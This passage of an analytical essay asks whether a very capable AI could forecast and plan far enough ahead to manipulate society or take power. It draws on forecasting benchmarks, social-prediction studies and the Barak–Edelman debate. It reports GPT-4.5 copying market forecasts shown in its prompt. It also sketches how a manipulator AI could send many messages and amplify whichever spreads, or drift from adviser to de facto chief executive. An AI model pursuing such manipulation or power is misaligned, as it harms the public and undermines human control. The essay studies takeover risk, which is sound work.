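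A more serious worry is that some AI systems may be copying other people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* repeats a finding by the ForecastBench team about GPT-4.5. When the prompt included the market's current forecast, the model submitted that exact number for 26 of 122 questions and a number very close to it for the rest.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses the market price as its baseline. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Among those with enough answered market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were shown, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, neither the best AI nor the best humans have shown that they noticed anything the market had missed.

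Some AI developers seem to make money by betting against markets. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with so many traders, a few would get very rich by luck. Another company, FutureSearch, had a more typical result, gaining 6 per cent since June on $100,000.

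### New questions, with people and AI side by side

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on old human scores by giving the same new questions to AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. When it launched its current programme in February, Metaculus (2026) said that AI could overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the AI systems (bots) to prevent copying. Metaculus then combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast, did the same for the ten best bots, and compared the two.

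Metaculus scores the teams by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 60 per cent and the bots gave it 50 per cent, the bots would score about −18 on that question. The table shows the bots' average score in each season for which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Metaculus and Wilson, 2026) reports a comparison. The third column converts that average into an equivalent probability gap on a yes-or-no question.

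| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 60% | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49% | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% | no |

The bots made no visible progress for four seasons, then nearly caught up with the Pros in less than a year. In spring the Pros still did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a small lead.

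The best individual people still outscore individual bots, but their lead is shrinking. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in spring, and only four did in summer. Bots, like people, score better in small teams. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak forecasters cancels the gain, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

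In September 2026 an AI also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest open to anyone, with hundreds of participants, and it rewards whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest. The questions that summer included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. According to Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

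The Cup is weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros, because its entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks it is close. He thinks its main advantage is how much research it can do, since it can do about a week of his work in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents.

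### More accurate is not the same as further ahead

An AI could forecast events three months ahead better than any human and still forecast events five years ahead as poorly as people do. Nearly all the tests measure short-range forecasting, so they provide little evidence about whether society is too unpredictable for long-range manipulation.

Suppose a forecaster's skill halves for every six months further ahead they forecast, which is an invented rate. If skill starts at 40 per cent, it falls to 20 per cent at six months, 10 per cent at one year and 2.5 per cent at two years. A rival who starts at 80 per cent is twice as skilful at every horizon, but still falls to 5 per cent at two years. The rival can forecast only six months further ahead with the same skill. Since skill can't exceed 100 per cent, even a forecaster who starts with perfect skill can forecast less than eight months further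 ahead than the first.

To predict events years further ahead, a forecaster would have to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon grows, perhaps by finding slow causes that others had missed. The comparison between superforecasters at 300 days and ordinary forecasters at 60 doesn't settle whether superforecasters can do this, because a single pair of horizons fits two possibilities with very different implications for long-range planning. Superforecasters might have a lead of 240 days at every level of accuracy, or their accuracy might decline five times more slowly, in which case they would be as accurate at five years as ordinary forecasters are at one.

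The AI tests can't settle this either, because their horizons are too short. Questions in the spring Metaculus tournament opened in January at the earliest and closed by May. The Cup lasts four months. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment points out that only a fraction of its questions have been resolved so far, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The Cassi system that Dominus analysed has 10 May 2026 in its name. If that is its start date, its July ranking depended on forecasts made at most about two months ahead.

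Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasts made years ahead. That is an informed guess, since competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test it. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), published by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, may eventually help test it. It shows forecasts by political experts, Metaculus users and three AI companies side by side, and readers can sort them by time horizon.

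Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes one possible shortcut as the dream experiment. Researchers would remove all information about modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast what came next. A model with no information from after 1990 could make 25-year forecasts that researchers could score the same day. But it is hard to make sure that no later information remains. A single article about the euro or the September 11 attacks could make the model seem much better at forecasting than it is. A model trained only on old text would also have much less to learn from, so it might do worse than a modern system would in the same position.

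### Forecasting what happens if someone acts

A manipulator needs to predict the effects of its own actions, which is different from answering the questions in these tournaments. For example, knowing that a minister has a 30 per cent chance of resigning by June is less useful to it than knowing how leaking a particular letter would change that chance.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reports that about a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, meaning questions about how likely one event is if another happens. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, researchers at the institute thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expected gradual improvement.

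Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what an action would do. Ministers who are the subject of leaked letters may already be in trouble, so they might resign more often than other ministers even if the letters made no difference. The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to separate causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times. Good results would show that an AI can reason about interventions in a world with fixed rules, but they would be weaker evidence that it can do so in real politics.

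AI forecasters may also do worse when the world is changing quickly. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time. This is sensible advice for most questions, but Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

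Some researchers think these misses are one large mistake, because progress in one area of AI tends to come with progress in others. Others suspect that forecasting from past rates works badly in this field. If they are right, forecasters could be least reliable in the conditions that a very capable AI would create.

### Is there a ceiling just above the best humans?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will never be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

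They accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, where fast calculation gives a huge advantage. But they think most of the remaining error in forecasting is irreducible, meaning that even the best possible model could not remove it, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that there is no reason to put the limit at the human level. The group agrees that some error is irreducible but points out that the apparent limit has risen over time. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, and an observer in 2010 would have thought the same of individual superforecasters. It adds that evolution never selected people for accurate probability forecasts, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the maximum.

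This is a good argument against assuming a ceiling at any particular level, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far above current performance. Athletes near the limits of the human body also keep breaking records, but by smaller and smaller amounts. AI Futures Project partly concedes this. It expects "some room to improve" in forecasting but says there may not be much, and calls the example well chosen.

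The results since then are compatible with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor never said that AI would fail to match people, so parity doesn't refute them. The bots' scores jumped almost to the Pros' level in spring 2026 and then barely moved in summer, as they would if the bots had reached a ceiling. But Wilson found that the change from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from chance, and a steadily improving system would also pass through the human level at some point.

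No test so far closely matches Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The Metaculus contests come nearest because they combine the forecasts of ten trained people, but their questions mix geopolitics with car deliveries, sport and cryptocurrencies. The prediction is also open to interpretation, since Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. If AI won by a few points because it was better calibrated, they could reasonably say they didn't mean this kind of win.

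The next few years of Metaculus seasons will be a better test, because the language models that the bots use will probably become much stronger. If the bots still only tie with the Pros, that will be hard to explain without a ceiling, at least for questions that close within a few months. If they start to win clearly and by a growing margin, Narayanan and Kapoor will have put the ceiling too low.

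## Do forecasts fail for lack of knowledge or because of luck?

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60 per cent chance of becoming law, and it fails by one vote. She may have missed something she could have known, such as one member's private promise to oppose it. Or the bill may have failed by chance, because a supporter's train broke down on the way to the vote. A more capable AI might have learned of the promise, but it could hardly have foreseen the breakdown.

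Extra intelligence can remove forecasting errors caused by ignorance, but not those caused by luck. Narayanan and Kapoor think luck already accounts for most of trained forecasters' errors about world politics. Researchers have studied the same question on smaller subjects, such as pop songs, social media posts and teenagers' school grades, where they can collect far more data and sometimes repeat the same events.

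### Separating quality from luck

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, start from a simple model. The success of a song, say, depends partly on stable features of the song, including how well it suits its audience, and partly on luck. They call the first part "skill", though "quality" is a clearer word for a song:

success = f(quality) + luck

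Here f is whatever rule turns quality into success. Songs of equal quality can differ in success only through luck, so the share of luck is

F = (average variance among songs of equal quality) / (variance among all songs)

Variance measures how widely results spread around their average. F ranges from 0, where quality decides everything, to 1, where luck does. Tennis is close to 0 and roulette is close to 1, with business and investing somewhere between.

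The usual score for forecasts of this kind is *R²*, which compares a forecaster's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (forecaster's total squared error) / (total squared error from guessing the average)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than the average scores 0. This score is what forecasting researchers call skill, the percentage reduction in error relative to a baseline, which here is the average.

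Someone who knew the quality of every song, and exactly how quality affects success, still could not predict the part of success that is due to luck. If luck accounts for a fraction F of the variance in success, the best possible R² is therefore 1 − F. For example, if luck accounts for 40 per cent of the variance, no forecast can achieve an R² above 0.6. The other 0.4 is *irreducible error*, the error that would remain with the best possible model given a stated body of information, here the quality of each song.

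A low R² doesn't show how much of the outcome is due to luck, because a forecaster who scores 0.2 may have reached a ceiling of 0.2 or may be far below a ceiling of 0.9. The most direct way to find out is to run the same competition between songs several times from the same starting conditions.

### The same songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab experiment. On its website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

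Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", which all began with zero downloads and kept separate counts. The worlds had the same songs and the same kinds of people, so any large differences between them had to come from luck, whose effects grew as people followed one another's choices.

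Showing the download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than among people who chose independently. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, in which the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

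Quality still affected a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by how popular a song was with the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that social influence puts "inherent limits" on prediction, however skilled or well informed the forecaster is. They suspect these limits are tighter in real markets, where advertising, critics and the media influence what people choose.

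The sensitivity that makes a market hard to predict may also make it easier to manipulate. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts describe a similar online market with 12,207 participants, some of whom saw false download counts that made unpopular songs look popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The best songs eventually recovered, so the deception couldn't reverse the whole ranking. But someone could still have helped a mediocre song without knowing which song would otherwise have won.

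### Why some posts spread and others don't

Each real social media post spreads only once, but there are many posts to study. Martin and colleagues collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They trained models on the first three weeks and predicted how many retweets each post in the last week would receive. Fewer than 3 per cent of these chains of retweets, which researchers call cascades, reached ten people.

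Models that used only the content of the post had an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised this to nearly 0.2. Adding the number of retweets the user's earlier posts had received produced the biggest improvement, to 0.42, or 0.48 on a smaller set of tweets with complete information. More information about the post then made almost no difference, so the best model still explained less than half of the variance.

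Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining error is luck, since one simple fact about the user predicted almost as well as all the information combined. That is suggestive, but the models had only coarse labels for content, such as the website and the topic. They couldn't distinguish a funny post from a dull one on the same subject, and a better reader might remove that kind of ignorance.

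Their simulations give more direct evidence, because they could set the quality of every post. They built an artificial network of 7 million users and simulated 8 billion cascades, running each combination of user and post 1,000 times. A post's quality was its infectiousness, the average number of people each sharer would get to share it.

When every post was equally infectious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could reach an R² of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15 per cent from post to post, the maximum fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for each post. This is probably because some posts were now more infectious, and such posts produce larger and more variable cascades. The remaining 40 per cent of the variance in that artificial world was due to luck, which no intelligence could have predicted.

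In another test, the forecaster could only estimate infectiousness. R² was 0.8 with a typical error of 20 per cent and dropped below 0.6 with an error of 30 per cent. This loss comes from ignorance, so an AI that judged posts more accurately than people do could recover it, but luck would still limit the accuracy of its forecasts.

These figures depend on the design of the artificial network, which is much simpler than real social media. R² also gives great weight to a few very large cascades, because it squares the errors, so a typical post may be easier to predict than the scores suggest. Martin and colleagues expect the limits for other social systems to be even lower, since data about them are harder to get. But a lack of data is a reason to expect more ignorance about those systems, and doesn't show that luck plays a larger part in them.

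### Forecasts get much better once something has started

Martin and colleagues deliberately studied only forecasts made before a post went out. They point out that "peeking", or watching the first part of a process before predicting the rest, generally works much better. Film studios have long known, for example, that a film's opening weekend is a good predictor of its total takings.

In *Predictability of Popularity*, Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016) tested peeking on songs, books, photos and links from four websites. Their models used data on the first five people to adopt each item, for example by marking a song as a favourite, to predict whether it would end up in the more popular half. The models were right up to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss, and those trained on one website worked about as well on the others.

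Sorting items into halves is easier than predicting exact numbers of retweets, so the 83 per cent is not directly comparable with an R² of 0.48. But longer observation also helped within a single study. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) reports that it is easier to tell whether a cascade with 25 reshares will get another 25 than whether one with 5 will get another 5.

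Peeking at early results improves a forecast partly because some of the luck has already happened. At the start, nobody can know which song the first few visitors to a website will like. An hour later, a forecaster can see this in the download counts, and those early downloads influence later ones, as early draws do in a Pólya urn. The later forecast can therefore avoid some of the error that was irreducible at the start.

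This gives an adaptive strategy a large advantage over a fixed plan. Suppose an AI wants a message to spread widely, and each message it writes has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If its plan depends on one particular message, it will probably fail. Without getting any better at predicting which message will work, the AI could send 60 different messages and build on whichever one spreads. It would then have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, provided each message spreads or fails independently of the others.

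Peeking at early success is less useful for learning how to make something succeed. Martin and colleagues write that such forecasts amount to claiming that "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today." Most of the accuracy that Shulman and colleagues found came from the speed of early adoption. When they compared only items that had reached the same number of adopters in the same time, accuracy fell below 65 per cent on every website. The remaining information, about who the early adopters were and how they were connected, was little help in predicting what would happen next.

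A manipulator that tracks its messages can therefore see which ones are spreading, but it may not know why, or how to make the others spread. It can still drop the failures, as long as new attempts take few resources and the failures do no lasting harm.

### Predicting individual lives

Many routes to power would depend on what particular people do, and individual lives are hard to predict several years ahead, even with a lot of information.

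The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge. Salganik, who was one of the Music Lab researchers, ran it with many colleagues in 2017 and reported the results in 2020. The challenge used a long-running survey of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Teams received thousands of facts about each family from the child's birth to age nine and predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

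*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports 160 submissions, which used methods ranging from ordinary statistics to machine learning. The data covered 4,242 families and 12,942 variables. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and only 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. The winning models were only modestly better than a regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

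A few thousand families may have been too little data for the models to learn from. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Births are difficult to predict*, using one of the richest sets of social data in the world. They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams had official records on the whole population going back to 1995, which covered about 6 million people in the target group. All the teams could use a much smaller survey, in which 1,382 people had known outcomes.

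The study scores models by *F1* (unrelated to the F for luck), which combines the share of new parents that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct:

F1 = 2 × (share found × share correct) / (share found + share correct)

The best model using official records identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of its positive predictions were correct, giving an F1 score of 0.59. The best survey model identified a similar share, 66 per cent, but 91 per cent of its positive predictions were correct, giving an F1 score of 0.76. A larger share of the people in the survey had a child, which makes a high score easier to get, but the survey model also made smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people.

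Adding more people to the data or using more advanced methods didn't help much. With the official records, adding people beyond about 100,000 improved predictions only marginally. A large language model trained on written descriptions of people's lives scored 0.57, slightly below a standard method based on decision trees. Asking people about their plans helped most. A simple model that used only whether and when people said they wanted children scored 0.64 on the survey. An AI that can talk to people may therefore learn things that a much larger database leaves out.

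Sivak and colleagues also directly estimated how much chance in reproduction limits prediction. They simulated couples, using medical research to set the chances of conceiving and of carrying a pregnancy to term, and added some births from failed contraception. A model given everyone's age, partnership status and firm intentions would have scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey. Chance in reproduction alone rules out perfect prediction, but it explains only part of the gap between 0.76 and 1. The rest could come from missing information, or from luck elsewhere in life, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

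Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the Fragile Families data again to see whether the original six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age fifteen. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average.

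A few outcomes were much more predictable, including height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But complicated models seldom added much. The median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was only 0.06. For height, the best model beat the single-variable one by 0.29, but the simple model caught up when the researchers added one more variable, the child's height compared with other children at age nine.

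This supports Barak's view that simple rules capture most of what anyone can predict, at least for this survey and these methods. The results come from half of the families, because the researchers are keeping the other half for a final check. The researchers also left out newer techniques, such as models already trained on many other tables of data, so the low scores don't show how well the best current AI could predict.

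### Low scores don't prove that luck is to blame

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any of this error irreducible without saying what information the forecaster has. They divide prediction error into four parts: flaws in the model, poor measurement of the outcome, incomplete or inaccurate input information, and true randomness. Nobody can measure the randomness separately, so we can't know how close today's forecasts are to the best possible accuracy.

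New kinds of information can lower forecasting error. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that predictions based on childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958 were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, predictions from genetic data or expert assessment. A researcher with only the usual survey answers might have mistaken some of what the essays revealed for luck.

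Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that to conclude from low scores that something is inherently unpredictable, researchers would need to have measured everything relevant and to have enough data and a wide enough range of models to come close to the best possible forecast. The Fragile Families Challenge had varied models, but its data were small for the number of variables and lacked some important facts. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, especially for young people in difficult circumstances. They mention a study of Americans in their forties in which the R² for hourly wages was 0.53.

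In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to look for the missing facts. One child had better grades than predicted because of strong support from people outside the immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded but a better one could have. Other predictions failed because of events after the survey, which no extra question could have revealed.

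Yan and Rahal's objection works well against anyone who infers luck from low scores alone. It has less force against Music Lab, where the same songs fared differently in different worlds. Someone who knew the order in which people would arrive, and what each of them liked, could still have predicted the winners better. But the website assigned people to worlds at random as they arrived, so nobody could have known this at the start. It makes little difference to a planner whether an event is truly random or only impossible to learn about in time.

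Yan and Rahal also accept that randomness matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Their example is that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than how they will vote three elections from now.

### From people and posts to institutions

None of these studies measured how predictable a parliament, a court or a company is. Institutions could be easier to predict than individuals, because individual accidents tend to cancel out in large groups. If each of a million people independently has a 15 per cent chance of having a child in the next three years, nobody can say which of them will, but the total will almost certainly be within 1,000 of 150,000. Cantrell and colleagues found a weak form of this effect within single families, where scales that combined several survey answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

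Individual accidents cancel out in a large group only if people act independently. Music Lab had thousands of visitors, yet its hits varied from world to world because people could see what others had chosen. Investors, party members and voters also watch one another, so large numbers alone don't make their behavior predictable.

Many important decisions also depend on only a few people. If a million independent voters each have a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, a yes majority is practically certain. With a committee of nine such voters, the chance of a yes majority is only 73 per cent. Members of a real committee persuade each other and make deals, so an outsider may not be able to treat their votes as independent.

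Institutions, however, have rules, budgets and timetables, unlike teenagers and tweets. A tax office will probably handle a routine form this year as it did last year, whoever is at the desk. Such regularities help a planner as long as the rules stay the same. The studies of individual lives avoided the problem of change over time by training and testing their models on people from the same period. Cantrell and colleagues warn that a model in real use has to predict a later period, when the patterns it learned may no longer hold.

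The advantage of watching first probably carries over in part to institutions. A bill that has passed its first vote is more likely to become law than one that nobody has introduced, and a manipulator can follow its progress as easily as anyone else. But the manipulator can't introduce 60 versions of the same bill and keep the one that does best. It may get only one attempt in several years, and a failed attempt could alert the people it was trying to influence.

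## Does greater intelligence stop paying off over long horizons?

Chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, but a more intelligent forecaster may get closer to that limit. Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence is a large advantage in work that people can check within days or months, but a small one in strategies that take many years to produce results. If they are right, a very capable AI would be a brilliant engineer but would be little better as a head of government than a person with good advisers.

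### Why the advantage might fade

Barak and Edelman compare how much ability the best possible forecast requires at different horizons. Looking out of the window is enough to predict whether it will be raining in one minute, while a three-day forecast takes satellites, a supercomputer and decades of research. Past the forecast horizon, extra skill adds nothing, because anyone can look up an equally good baseline.

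Barak and Edelman cite Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions, which simple rules can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which even sophisticated statistics can't. Effort helps most on the questions in between. They think that engineers, doctors and lawyers work mostly in this middle range, while political leaders and chief executives often have to make decisions about less predictable questions.

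They therefore expect AI to excel at tasks whose results people can check soon. Such tasks also suit AI training, because the system gets a grade after each attempt. If the grade comes only at the end of a long series of steps, and any step can lead to a dead end, very few attempts produce a useful signal. With a 2 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, 36 per cent of attempts get through 50 steps, but only about 1 in 24,000 gets through 500. An AI learning chess can return to an earlier position and try another move, which a company cannot do.

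People resisting a hostile AI would have short-term AI systems of their own. Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they deny that it would dominate all others in the areas that matter most. If short-term AI provides most of the useful power, people can use it and make the long-term decisions themselves.

### An adviser and a chief executive

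Barak and Edelman imagine two firms that use AI in different ways. In the firm with a human chief executive, an AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and may recommend one, but a person decides. The adviser has to explain how its proposal would improve something that people can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could check a few months later whether the share had grown.

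The AI chief executive's strategy need not improve anything measurable along the way, and it pays off only if the company follows it to the end. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to such a strategy. Boards already find it hard to judge human chief executives, even in hindsight. Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but failed at NeXT, a rather similar computer company, and people still disagree about Jack Welch's record at General Electric.

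The adviser model relies on answers often being easier to check than to find. Quantum mechanics took generations of physicists to discover, but undergraduates can now learn it. Perhaps an AI could likewise explain a strategy that no person would have thought of. That would help people stay in charge, but it would also mean that greater intelligence pays off in long-range planning, at least in finding the plan.

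An AI adviser may also end up acting as chief executive. A person can read perhaps a few hundred pages a day, while an AI could read every complaint, sales record and memo in a large company. If managers learn that overruling the AI usually loses them money, they will do it less and less. The company would then be following a long-term strategy built up from the AI's many short-term recommendations, even though a human still signed the decisions.

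### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from Sweden, where almost all young men used to take an army enlistment test at about 18. The test scored their cognitive ability from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The figures come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), a study of Sweden's local politicians and members of parliament.

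| Occupation (men only) | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

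Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership. If it were, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in that ability, about three standard deviations above average, and they clearly don't. Large companies pay their chief executives about three times what doctors earn, so it would be surprising if they were all overlooking better candidates.

But we would also expect a low average if leaders need several different strengths. Suppose a job depends equally on nine unrelated traits, one of them intelligence, and companies choose people whose combined score is 2.5 standard deviations above average, higher than 99.4 per cent of the population. On average, those people will be only 2.5/√9, or 0.83, standard deviations above the population average on each trait. The heads of large Swedish companies have almost exactly this average for intelligence, yet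 in the example extra intelligence helps just as much at the top of the range as in the middle. AI Impacts makes the same point about charisma. If companies have to accept less intelligence to get more charisma, that would explain the Swedish data even if the advantage of intelligence does not fade over long horizons.

The best study of these executives, *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), supports this explanation. It combined scores for cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 per cent on the combined score, and chief executives differed from other highly skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability. Their pay rose almost in a straight line with each trait, with no sign of levelling off.

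The same study also gives Barak and Edelman some support. The traits were only weakly related to pay and company size. An earlier version of *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* reports that more than a hundred other managers scored higher on these traits than the median large-company chief executive, which suggests that many other factors help decide who gets the job. Knüpfer told Science Norway that the chief executives in the study "do not belong to any kind of 'cognitive elite'".

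This is harder to connect to time horizons. Doctors differ from mayors in many ways besides how far ahead they plan, and medical schools select students partly by grades, which favours people who test well. Some very long projects also attract people with exceptional scores. A reader of Barak and Edelman's blog cited the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Another mathematician, Grigori Perelman, turned the outline into a proof about twenty years later.

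The test also provides no evidence about intelligence far above the human range. Its top score covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average, or about 4 per cent of men, so it can't even distinguish the very clever from the exceptional.

Barak and Edelman expect no dramatic change as intelligence rises above the human range, based on an analogy with computers. Once a computer passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it can in principle carry out any calculation that any other computer can. They think humans passed a similar threshold long ago, and that what a society can achieve now depends more on its combined resources, including its books and machines, than on any individual mind. But two computers that can do the same calculations in principle may differ a millionfold in speed. An AI that could do in an hour an analysis that would take a ministry ten years would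 have a practical advantage, even if the ministry could eventually reach the same result.

### Does the argument rule out human planning too?

People sometimes carry out long-range plans, so chaos doesn't make such planning impossible for every intelligence. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA did so in 1969, despite two unforeseen events, Kennedy's assassination and a fatal fire.

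This reply does not apply to Barak and Edelman, because they claim only that extra intelligence adds little. But their claim is true only if people have already found most of the usable patterns, since otherwise a more intelligent planner could find the rest and plan better.

People have missed valuable patterns before. In the 1770s the French government sold life annuities, which paid a yearly sum for as long as a chosen person lived, and charged the same price whatever that person's age. Bankers in Geneva chose healthy young girls, bought annuities on groups of about thirty of them, and sold shares to investors. Nobody could predict when any particular girl would die, but their average lifespan was predictable decades ahead, and the French treasury hadn't accounted for this in its prices.

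The investors did well until the Revolution. France then paid them in paper money that rapidly lost its value, and in 1797 it repudiated two-thirds of its debt. The bankers had been right about mortality, which changes slowly, but their profits also depended on the French state, which collapsed within a few years. Better knowledge gave them an advantage over a long horizon, but an event they hadn't foreseen took most of it away.

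The number of such patterns still undiscovered is hard to estimate. The small gains from complicated models of people's lives suggest that familiar survey data contain few of them. But weather and political forecasting have both improved within living memory, so there were still useful patterns to find a few decades ago. An AI could also search records in hundreds of languages that no person has time to read. It would be odd if the useful patterns had run out just as the first systems able to search this widely appeared. This is a reason to expect an AI to have some advantage, but it doesn't show how large that advantage would be.

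### A smaller advantage can still be worth having

AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman misdescribe what happens in chaotic systems. Even when no detailed forecast is possible, it can take a lot of intelligence to find the best rules of thumb and to know when to use them. So the skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't necessarily fall as the horizon grows, but each additional bit of intelligence improves performance less.

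Suppose one forecaster removes 95 per cent of the baseline's error at one day, 40 per cent at three months and 2 per cent at five years. A more intelligent rival might remove 98, 65 and 4 per cent. The rival's lead is largest at three months. It is small at one day because both forecasters are nearly perfect, and small at five years because little is predictable. On this view, Barak and Edelman are right about where AI would have its greatest advantage, but it would still have an advantage of 2 percentage points at five years.

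How much 2 points matter depends on how many decisions they can be applied to. They would be almost useless to someone making a single decision, but an investor who could spread money over thousands of independent five-year bets might become very rich. A manipulator trying to gain power would probably be somewhere in between, with more than one opportunity but far fewer than thousands.

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that intelligence helps much with persuasion. They point out that being cleverer is little help in talking a dog into giving up a bone, or a child into giving up a toy. But people usually get the bone by offering the dog something it prefers, and they are much better at this than another dog would be. The example suggests that clever arguments are of limited use on a listener who can't follow them, but it is less reassuring about an AI that can offer people things they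 want.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

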